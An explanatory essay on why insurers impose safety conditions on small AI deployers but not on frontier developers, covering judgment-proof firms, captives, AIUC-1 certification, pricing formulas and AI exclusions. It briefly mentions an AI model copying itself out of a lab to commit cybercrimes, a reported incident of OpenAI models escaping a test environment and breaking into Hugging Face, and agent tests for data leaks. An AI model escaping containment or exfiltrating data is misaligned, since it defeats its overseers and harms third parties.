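# Why insurer oversight reaches small AI deployers but not frontier developers

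## How insurers impose safety conditions, and which firms escape them

Liability insurance pays the damages that a person or firm owes for harming others. The buyer pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer agrees to pay claims up to a maximum called the policy limit. In most cases the insurer also hires and pays the lawyers who defend the buyer against those claims. The contract also contains exclusions, which are clauses that remove specific kinds of loss from the policy. Drivers, doctors, builders and airlines all carry liability insurance, some by choice and some because the law requires it.

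An insurer that must pay for a firm's accidents has a reason to care how the firm behaves, so some lawyers and economists see insurance as a private form of safety regulation. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a young market in which start-ups compete to price AI risk and offer dedicated cover, mostly to reassure business customers who do not yet trust the technology. Much of that cover concerns deployers, meaning companies that use someone else's AI model in their own products or operations, and the small firms that sell to them. Frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly bear their own large losses. Insurers therefore have the least influence over the firms that could cause the greatest harm. This is partly because of how insurers influence their customers,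 and partly because rich firms have reasons not to buy insurance.

### The tools

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways insurers regulate: risk-based pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to cover and on what terms), contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and a shorter version for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe insurers using most of these methods.

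An insurer can refuse an applicant. Before deciding, it asks for a long application form and may check the answers, for instance with a site survey where the risk is pollution. A refusal does more harm when others require the applicant to have cover. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most people cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, that most American states forbid driving without liability cover, and that doctors, lawyers and engineers struggle to practise without it. In those settings the insurer controls entry to the activity. A firm that needs no policy to operate can carry on after a refusal, bearing the whole risk itself.

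Instead of refusing coverage, an insurer can attach conditions to it. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, environmental insurers require customers to follow codes written by private groups that go further than the law. If a customer breaks such a condition, the insurer may have grounds to withhold payment on a claim.

Premiums put gentler pressure on customers. An insurer can charge less to a customer who takes precautions, or adjust the price each year to the customer's record of losses (experience rating). Car insurers often gave discounts of around 20 percent to owners who fitted a Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken this to a tax on risk. The insurer only has to charge more to owners without the device, while a regulator has to decide whether everyone must fit it. Those who can reduce risk cheaply will then do so. This assumes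 that the insurer can tell who has taken the precaution.

A deductible makes the policyholder pay the first part of each loss, so an accident still costs it money. Insurers also inspect risks directly. Pollution insurers send engineers to look at how a landfill is built, and car insurers offer devices that record how a customer drives. Checking every application in full would cost too much, so insurers accept most answers at face value and investigate closely only when a customer makes a claim. If the customer lied about something material, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing, which encourages applicants to answer honestly.

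Insurers also pay for safety research. The American car insurance industry funds the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings, and insurers developed many of the standards behind modern fire codes. Such research benefits everybody, so no single driver or homeowner would pay for it. An insurer that covers a large part of the market saves enough on claims to justify the expense.

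Once an insurer has collected the premium, it saves money whenever an accident is prevented, and an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can undercut its rivals. But *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers also have reasons to preserve risks, because risks create demand for policies. Other scholars dispute how often insurers act on this incentive.

### Whether the tools reduce harm

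The standard objection is moral hazard, which means that people have less reason to avoid an accident if they will not bear its cost. Each tool above improves safety overall only if it more than makes up for that loss of care.

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often succeed in imposing safety conditions, because they gather far more data about accidents than any court does and lose money when they misjudge a risk, while an agency that sets a bad standard does not pay for the resulting harm. The law requires a manufacturer to take "due care", which could mean almost anything, and its insurer turns that into a list of things to fix. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that all insurers do this. Health insurers, who often cover people in groups, have little idea which products their customers use and do not try to influence the choice. A product liability insurer underwrites one manufacturer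 at a time and asks about its designs, quality controls and suppliers.

The main critics are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, who replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers use these tools, but argue that the results should be compared with the harm that would occur without insurance. If insurance makes a firm careless and the insurer's inspections only make it as careful as before, nobody is safer than if the firm had never bought insurance. Deductibles are the clearest example, because Abraham and Schwarcz see a deductible as simply a part of the loss that the firm has not insured. In their view, insurers' efforts count as regulation only if they reduce harm below the level without insurance, and they think the obstacles to that are severe.

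*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30 percent safer still. The study compares monitored with unmonitored driving among insured drivers, so it cannot settle whether insured drivers are safer than they would be without insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, whom Trout also cites, found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out cover. The evidence from workers' compensation, the American system under which employers must insure against injuries to staff, is more favorable to insurers. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that it lowers injury rates more than ordinary lawsuits or direct regulation do. But the law made employers liable without fault at the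 same time as it required them to insure, so it is hard to say which of the two lowered injury rates.

Insurers sometimes fail to improve firms' conduct. Insurers of company directors often do little to prevent corporate misconduct, and insurers against employment claims have tended to coach employers in how to avoid being sued, which employers can do without treating staff properly. Liability insurers pay for a firm's liability, which the firm can reduce by keeping worse records as well as by having fewer accidents. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and favours strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless, partly because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

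Trout's 2025 article tries to recast the dispute as a question whose answer varies by industry. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market that would gain if policymakers accepted the case for insurance. Trout did the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

The framework starts with an uninsured firm and the factors that already distort its incentives. The firm may have too little money to pay for the harm it could do, or expect a government rescue. It may be racing a competitor, or run by people who underrate rare disasters. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit, but the insurer also tries to reduce losses. The net regulatory effect is the reduction in harm from the insurer's efforts minus the increase from moral hazard. If the firm was already taking the right amount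 of care, there was nothing to correct, so the effect cannot be positive. How much of the potential benefit an insurer achieves depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

Trout answers Abraham and Schwarcz only in part, accepting their baseline and identifying conditions under which insurers could do better, but not measuring how often they do or how large the effects are. A firm whose product hurts its customers has a reason to be careful even without an insurer, because those customers will go elsewhere. That pressure is missing when an accident hurts strangers, and if the accident is also rare and enormous, neither the firm nor its managers will have learned from experience. Trout sees the greatest potential for insurers to improve safety in this last category, where losses exceed $100 million. One AI example is a model that copies itself out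 of a laboratory during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Such accidents would come mainly from frontier developers.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The best-studied of these distortions arises when a firm is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay in full for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of a hundred million dollars that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company can lose no more than it has, so it may build a plant it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

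Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, sets out the mathematics. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, h the harm, and A the firm's assets. Society would like the firm to minimise x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm will instead minimise

x + p(x)·min(A, h),

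because it pays the harm or everything it owns, whichever is less.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an accident does $200 billion of harm, and a firm that spends x billion dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.05e^(−x), which is 5 percent if it spends nothing. The firm keeps spending until its expected payment falls to $1 billion, because beyond that point another dollar of care saves it less than a dollar. A firm able to pay the full $200 billion starts with an expected payment of 0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion. Cutting that tenfold takes ln 10, or about $2.30 billion, of spending, which is also the best amount for society.

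A firm with assets of 40 starts with an expected payment of only 0.05 × 40 = 2. It spends ln 2, or 0.69, to halve that payment and then stops, which leaves the chance of an accident five times what it should be. A firm with assets of 20 starts with an expected payment of 1 and spends nothing.

The firm with assets of 40 now buys a policy that pays the first 20 of any claim. After an accident, the insurer pays 20 and the firm still loses its 40, so the victims receive 60 of the 200 they are owed. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charges a premium of 20 × p(x), more care lowers both the premium and the risk to the firm's own assets. The firm then spends ln 3, or 1.10, on care, as if it had 60 at stake. If the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is and charges a fixed premium, the firm has only its own 40 to protect and spends 0.69, as before.

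| Firm's assets and cover ($ billions) | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or more, no insurance | 2.30 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 3.30 |
| 40, no insurance | 0.69 | 2.5% | 5.0 | 1.69 |
| 20, no insurance | 0 | 5% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 40, first 20 insured, premium follows care | 1.10 | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.10 |
| 40, first 20 insured, fixed premium | 0.69 | 2.5% | 5.0 | 2.19 |

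The two insured rows leave out one effect of the premium. The firm pays it out of the same assets that it would lose in an accident, so it has slightly less to protect. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. Including it would lower 0.69 to about 0.68 and 1.10 to about 1.09.

Ordinary moral hazard does not appear in the table because an accident ruins the firm with 40 whether or not it has the policy. It would appear for a firm that could pay the whole 200. With the first 20 insured at a fixed premium, that firm would have 180 of its own money at stake and would spend 2.20 on care instead of 2.30. With all 200 insured at a fixed premium, it would spend nothing. Insurance without monitoring therefore does the most damage at firms that can pay their debts, while insurance with monitoring does the most good at firms that cannot.

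The last column shows why firms rarely produce this benefit unprompted. Buying the policy whose premium depends on care would raise the firm's expected cost from 1.69 to 2.10, because part of the premium pays for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Society would still gain, because expected harm would fall by about 1.7 while the extra care would cost about 0.4. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm in this position never buys cover voluntarily. This is the main economic argument for an insurance mandate, a legal duty to hold insurance or equivalent security before carrying on an activity.

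Even the fixed premium has one benefit, which is that it raises the cost of entering the business from 1.69 to about 2.19. A firm that would earn 2 from its project goes ahead without insurance but drops the project if it has to insure. Dropping it is right because the care and expected harm total 5.69. Trout makes the same point about AI, that an insurer who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one can still slow down a company that deploys at larger scale by charging it more.

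Whether an insurance mandate is worth having therefore depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care a firm takes. Shavell compares a mandate with a simpler rule that only firms with a certain amount of assets may take part. The best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care, but it may do worse if they cannot. In the 1986 paper, Shavell suggests that insurers can verify a safety device fairly easily but have much more trouble verifying conduct, such as how well an electricity company trains its operators. Much of what makes a frontier model safe or unsafe is conduct in this sense, including testing before release and the decision to delay a release.

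The model leaves out several factors, which do not all push the result in the same direction. Firms have less reason to skimp on care under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the court sets the standard at 2.30 in this example, any firm with assets above about 74 will meet it, because doing so costs less than the firm would expect to pay if it were careless. The firm with assets of 40 still prefers to be negligent. Spending on care also reduces the assets that victims can collect, which makes care slightly cheaper for a firm near ruin, though the effect is small when accidents are rare.

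A bigger omission is the firm's future profits. A ruined firm loses these as well as its present assets, so a company that expects to make a fortune has more to lose. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, this can lead a firm to take more care than is efficient if an accident is the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is running out of money, the firm takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because safety spending makes ordinary bankruptcy more likely. A start-up spending its investors' capital could be in either position. Trout tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof for the losses that matter, and economists have found the judgment-proof effect among oil drillers.

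### Why large firms keep their own risks

A firm that can pay for its accidents may still not want insurance. Individuals accept premiums somewhat above their expected losses because they fear a loss that would upend their lives. Mayers and Smith (1982), in *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, argued that this reasoning does not apply to a company with many shareholders. Each shareholder can own small stakes in a hundred companies, so a fire or lawsuit at one hardly affects their wealth. Because they have already spread the risk at almost no cost, they have no reason to let the company pay an insurer to spread it again.

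Yet companies do buy a lot of insurance. *Financing and the Demand for Corporate Insurance* (Grace and Rebello, 1993) cites a 1990 survey in which the average corporation spent almost $6 million on property and liability cover and the largest buyer spent $162 million. Mayers and Smith sought the explanation in costs other than risk itself. According to Seigfreid's synopsis of their article, insurance makes an expensive bankruptcy less likely, and insurers handle claims more cheaply than a firm that rarely sees one. Bondholders demand cover so that shareholders cannot gamble with the firm's assets, and insurers can monitor managers when ownership is too scattered for shareholders to do so easily. Tax rules may also favour premiums over irregular losses.

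Several of these reasons to buy insurance weaken as a firm grows. Bankruptcy costs rise more slowly than firm size, so a very large firm gains relatively less from avoiding bankruptcy. It can also employ its own claims staff and safety engineers. In Grace and Rebello's model, if the most profitable firms in an industry are also the safest, and insurers cannot tell them apart from the rest, insurance is overpriced for those firms and they choose to bear their own losses. A frontier developer that believes its safety work is better than its rivals', but cannot prove it to an underwriter, would also consider insurance overpriced.

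However, diversification protects shareholders but not the people the firm injures. It also doesn't protect a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, and who might therefore want insurance that a pension fund with the same shares would consider a waste.

A firm that bears its own losses is self-insured, whether or not it sets money aside for them. The most formal version of self-insurance is the pure captive, an insurance company owned by the one firm it insures. The parent firm sets up a subsidiary, provides its capital, and gets it an insurance licence in a state or country that welcomes captives. The parent then pays premiums to the subsidiary, which pays the parent's claims. Parents do this to spread the cost of losses over the years, to cover risks that ordinary insurers exclude and, in some places, to save tax. Trout's 2026 essay reports that Google and Microsoft already use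 captives, and predicts that other large AI companies will follow if insurers exclude AI catastrophes.

A captive formally has all of an insurer's tools, but it cannot refuse its owner. It can charge one division more than another for a bad record, and some do. But its directors answer to the parent, and any loss it pays ultimately reduces the parent's wealth. In the worked example, a firm that moves 20 of its 40 in wealth into a captive still loses 40 in an accident and still spends 0.69 on care. Trout concludes that pure captives are too dependent on their owners to act as a check on the industry, and proposes a mandate that would bar them. In a mutual, by contrast, the policyholders own the insurer jointly, so the other members pay for one member's recklessness and no single member controls the board.

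Captives can still face some outside scrutiny from the companies they deal with. A captive often lacks the licence or credit rating that a law or a business partner requires, so the parent uses a fronting insurer, an established company that issues the policy in its own name and passes most or all of the risk to the captive by contract. If the captive fails, the fronting insurer still owes the claimants, so it examines the captive's accounts and asks for collateral. These checks address whether the captive can pay, and a fronting insurer that holds enough collateral has little reason to worry about how the parent tests its products.

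Reinsurers, which insure other insurers against their own losses, have more at stake. Captives buy reinsurance too. A captive might keep the first $50 million of each loss and have reinsurers bear the next $200 million. Like an ordinary insurer, those reinsurers can ask questions, exclude a risk, set a price or refuse cover, but their influence is limited to the layer of losses they have agreed to pay for. If the captive buys no reinsurance, or if its reinsurers exclude AI, the only outsiders who stand to lose money are the firm's investors and its potential victims.

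Among firms that buy insurance, insurers tend to watch large ones more closely than small ones, because an inspection costs much the same whatever the size of the policy. An insurer may spend $100,000 examining a customer who pays $5 million a year, but will send a questionnaire to one who pays $5,000. Trout finds that insurers make much greater efforts with large commercial clients than with consumers and small businesses, and that very large policy limits strengthen the effect, since an insurer facing one ruinous claim cannot wait to learn the odds from years of small ones. In workers' compensation too, the safety gains that Ben-Shahar and Logue attribute to experience rating were clearest among larger employers.

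By this reasoning, a frontier developer that bought several billion dollars of cover would face closer inspection than almost any deployer. It escapes inspection to the extent that it bears its own losses, whether by choice or because no insurer will cover them. A small deployer with a modest policy has transferred its risk to an insurer, but the insurer may have required little more than a completed form.

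## Insurance for companies that deploy AI

Most companies that use AI have no insurance policy that mentions it. If a company's chatbot gives a customer bad financial advice, or its hiring software discriminates, the company claims on the professional or employment policy it already holds. The insurer may have to pay under what is called silent cover, because nothing in the wording excludes AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent cover accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little human supervision, for example by placing orders or changing software. An insurer that has never asked whether a customer runs such a system has set no conditions on its use.

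A few policies that cover AI by name come with safety conditions. The best documented is from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

### From application to claim

A company that wants AIUC's cover must first have its agent certified under AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard contains more than 50 controls, covering areas such as security, reliability and privacy. For example, to limit hallucination, where a model states false things as fact, the standard calls for filters that check answers against source material and for citations that users can see.

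The company chooses which agent to submit and picks an auditor from those AIUC has accredited. The auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes a report, while AIUC runs the technical tests, in which it tries to make the agent hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit happens once a year.

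Underwriters need more than a certificate, because the same certified model is a bigger risk when it trades shares than when it summarises documents. Trout and colleagues recommend asking whether the agent deals with the public, whether it carries out actions or only suggests them, who in the company is responsible for it, and whether that person understands the safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An agent that can do all three could read a malicious email and then send the company's secrets to whoever wrote it.

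AIUC's policies pay up to $50 million per customer. Typical premiums are not public. AIUC's chief executive told Fortune that systems passing the audit could get better terms, as cars with airbags do, but there is no published discount to check this against.

For renewals, Trout and colleagues favour an audit in two rounds, with time in between to fix whatever the auditor finds. A company keeps its terms if it fixes the problems; otherwise it pays more or loses its cover. A lapsed certificate could also give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. The insurer needs the agent's logs to work out what went wrong after a claim, which is one reason to require logging from the start.

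Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, finds several weaknesses in this arrangement. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company can certify one product and leave out a riskier one. Auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they examine. A company can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social effects with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

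AIUC's founders reply that bad certificates would cost them money, since their insurance would have to pay for the losses. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the AI security firm Mindgard, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. On this account, AIUC designs and prices the policies and earns a commission, while a licensed partner issues them and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. AIUC would still suffer if its partners lost money and left, but less severely and more slowly than if it paid the claims itself.

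### Other policies on sale

A September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes several competing products. The agency Armilla sells policies, backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital, that cover hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations up to $25 million. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI and targets medium and large companies.

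Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, insures the performance of a particular AI system. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. If a lender buys a tool that should misjudge no more than 2 percent of mortgage applications and it misjudges 5 percent, the policy pays without anyone having to prove negligence. Munich Re has to examine the system before it can agree to a target. But the insurer has a stake only in that target, and a tool could meet its error target while still treating some applicants unfairly.

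Insurers that explicitly cover AI do not always test the systems they insure. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI, which is more than most insurers do, but they rely on a questionnaire rather than testing. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so it excludes most small deployers.

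### What insurers lack

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for pricing an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time the system is used, and exposure is how much it is used. Two other factors adjust for the system's design and the industry. Accumulation is an extra charge for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once.

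Suppose an agent handles 10 million conversations a year, one in a million leads to a claim, and a claim costs $40,000. The expected loss is $400,000. Good safeguards multiply this by 0.9, a risky sector by 1.5 and accumulation by 1.2, which brings it to $648,000. With a profit margin of 10 percent, the premium is $720,000. If the chance of a claim were twice as high, so would be the premium, and the company would have a strong reason to make its agent safer. (These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the insurer's running costs.)

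The one-in-a-million figure is hard to estimate. Insurers normally get such figures from years of claims, which they don't have for AI agents. Trout and colleagues suggest using test results instead, since tests measure the current system and can reveal differences between similar products. But tests are poor at measuring rare failures. Even if an agent passed 5,835 tests without a failure, and the tests resembled ordinary use, the insurer could only be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,900 conversations. At 10 million conversations a year, that could mean up to about 5,000 failures. Testing can expose a bad agent and show how much damage an attacker could do, but insurers can't use it to predict whether a good agent will produce ten claims a year or a hundred.

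Incident records would help, but they are sparse. Companies settle many lawsuits privately, public databases rarely record what an incident cost, and a failing agent often keeps producing plausible wrong answers, so nobody notices. CSIS says insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. It wants the federal government to build an incident database, modelled on the system American aviation staff use to report near misses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data, though each insurer has a commercial reason to keep its data to itself.

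CSIS also points to the wide range of AI losses, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. It wrongly attributes both losses to the same kind of failure. Air Canada's own chatbot made a mistake, whereas criminals used AI to defraud Arup. An insurer could separate those risks fairly easily.

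Accumulation of losses is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the enterprise market for access to AI models, so one defective model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Insurers have no established way to estimate such losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model for now. This would protect insurers but leave deployers without cover for faults they could neither see nor fix.

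### Who has bought AI cover

ElevenLabs says it was the first company to take out a policy backed by AIUC-1. It is not a typical small deployer, since it makes its own speech models and employees at more than three quarters of the Fortune 500 use its technology. One of its customers, which built a voice agent to answer property enquiries, got its certificate in four weeks. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform start up to 75 percent of the way to certification because the platform already includes many of the safeguards. A small company can therefore meet many of the conditions by choosing a certified supplier.

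No reliable total exists for AI insurance premiums in 2026. Trout and colleagues ask American regulators and Lloyd's to start collecting the number of policies and the premiums paid, as regulators already do for cyber insurance, a market worth about $16 billion a year worldwide. Demand appears strong. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and more than 90 percent said they needed cover for generative AI. Over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. However, these are only survey answers, and many of these companies may already have silent cover at no extra cost.

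EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that many AI policies cover risks that existing policies may have covered already. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, says a cyber or property policy might pay when an AI logistics platform breaks down, and a directors' policy might pay when a company overstates what its AI can do. This overlap makes it harder for insurers to impose safety conditions, because a company has little reason to submit to an audit for protection it already has. It has more reason to do so once its existing insurer removes that protection.

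### Exclusions

Insurers have begun to introduce exclusions for AI. Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. Insurance Journal (2026) describes these forms and a much broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

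| Exclusion | Where it applies | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
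| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of AI, including failure to spot someone else's AI content |

The ISO forms matter less to many deployers than their publicity suggests. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the mistake causes no injury, property damage or defamation, so a general liability policy would not have covered it anyway. That sort of claim falls under professional liability insurance, where Berkley's exclusion applies. CSIS reports that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse payment based on an accusation alone.

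More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and regulators have done little to stop them. CSIS cites a news report that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, gives an approval rate of just over 41 percent for filings up to late April. The two figures may measure different things. In the Big “I” data, regulators had rejected under 1 percent of filings, which suggests that most of the rest were still awaiting a decision.

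Approval allows an insurer to use the form but does not require it to. AIG obtained this permission but said it had no current plans to use it. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. But by November, Lucas (2026) was telling insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions that the agents' association describes are for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's main policy has reached its limit. A company might therefore have AI cover for the first million dollars of a claim and none for the next five million.

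CSIS reproduces a chart, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that shows which of 14 kinds of AI risk are covered by each of eight types of insurance. It marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. That figure overstates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss. Seven of the eight types exclude patent claims, for example, but specialist intellectual property insurance covers them. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes a more realistic danger, which is that insurers separately narrow their policies until none covers a particular loss.

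An exclusion could make a deployer more careful, since the company would bear its own losses. It could also lead the company to use less AI, which would prevent some accidents, though CSIS regards it as a cost to the economy. Neither happens if the company doesn't know about the exclusion, and Lucas reports that most brokers' clients have not checked for one.

### Why a small deployer accepts conditions

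A lawsuit that a large company would barely notice can put a small one out of business, but in Shavell's model that risk alone does not lead the small company to buy insurance. The added pressure comes from customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. All three had ties to AIUC when they wrote this, but businesses have routinely refused suppliers who can't show proof of insurance since long before AI.

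Once a contract with a large customer depends on the policy, a small vendor can't negotiate much with its insurer. It has no captive insurer of its own, and no outside insurer will rewrite its standard terms for a customer paying a few thousand dollars. The vendor can still look for a less demanding insurer. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions because these make their policies less attractive. Competition for customers also discourages strict audits. The large customer's insurance requirement only helps if it specifies AI cover, since an ordinary liability policy may satisfy a contract that only requires "insurance".

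### How many deployers face real conditions

Nobody has counted the deployers who go through repeated technical testing, but they must be a very small minority, because few insurers offer policies that involve it and those insurers started only recently. More deployers answer questions about AI on an application form, but even this was uncommon in mid-2025, when the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in its market. The survey found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI, and that most answers rested on opinion. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

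The largest group of deployers is almost certainly the one with silent cover, whose insurers have asked them nothing. The 90 percent figure measures insurers' exposure, not the number of companies, so it doesn't mean nine in ten deployers. Some companies have already lost this cover, and more will as policies come up for renewal. Close supervision of small deployers by insurers is therefore mostly a prediction. So far, it describes only a few technology vendors that sell to large, cautious customers.

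### Whether the conditions reduce harm

No study shows that insurers' conditions reduce the harm AI agents cause. Such a study would have to compare similar agents with and without those conditions, and there are too few insured agents and too few claims to do that. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. That may mean deployers have caused little harm so far, or that their failures rarely become public.

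AIUC calculated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold annually, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy. Insurance can't explain the fall, because AIUC-1 only appeared in 2025 and hardly anyone held such insurance. Better models and more experienced users are more likely causes.

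There is still reason to expect some benefit from the testing, because it can find faults before customers do. ElevenLabs says the process made its property client's agent safer, which is plausible, though ElevenLabs is praising its own product. A company could get the same tests without buying insurance, but an insurer adds a financial penalty for skipping them. It will take several years of claims to learn whether this outweighs the moral hazard.

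### Whether the pressure reaches developers

Deployers could in principle pass an insurer's demands on to the developer of the model they use, by switching to a model that is cheaper to insure or insisting on better contract terms. At present, though, developers' contracts shift risk onto deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports similar terms at Anthropic and other developers, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A deployer that pays $60,000 a year for a model and then loses a $5 million lawsuit over its output can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. The same cap applies to the deployer's insurer, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, but only with the rights its customer had.

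According to CSIS, even large deployers routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they have only a handful of frontier models to choose from. Customers have won one concession, on copyright. After Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover copyright claims over its AI tools, OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months. These promises changed who pays for a lawsuit but did not require anyone to test a model differently.

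Insurance for companies that deploy AI doesn't extend insurer oversight to frontier developers. AIUC-1 contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model. If insurers also exclude losses caused by that model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, they don't pay when a defective model causes a loss, so they have little reason to charge more for one model than another. An insurer that covered those losses could set premiums by model, and a large enough difference might lose an unsafe developer some customers. Trout and colleagues instead propose that developers partner with insurers and give them data on how deployers use their models. An insurer that relied on OpenAI for that data would find it awkward to penalise the company.

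Some accidents also involve no deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no terms to enforce. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published its paper in September.

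## What OpenAI and Anthropic insure and what they bear themselves

Little is publicly known about the insurance that OpenAI and Anthropic hold. Most of what is known comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources, and from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed a year later.

### OpenAI's cover

OpenAI had used Aon, a large insurance broker, which arranges cover but does not bear the risk. People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the newspaper that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but another person put the figure much lower. Dey, who summarised the account for Reuters, notes that Reuters could not verify it. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits it already faced.

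A policy of $300 million is six times the largest that AIUC offers a deployer. But according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), investors had by then put about $60 billion into OpenAI. That is two hundred times as much, so the policy made very little difference to what the company could pay.

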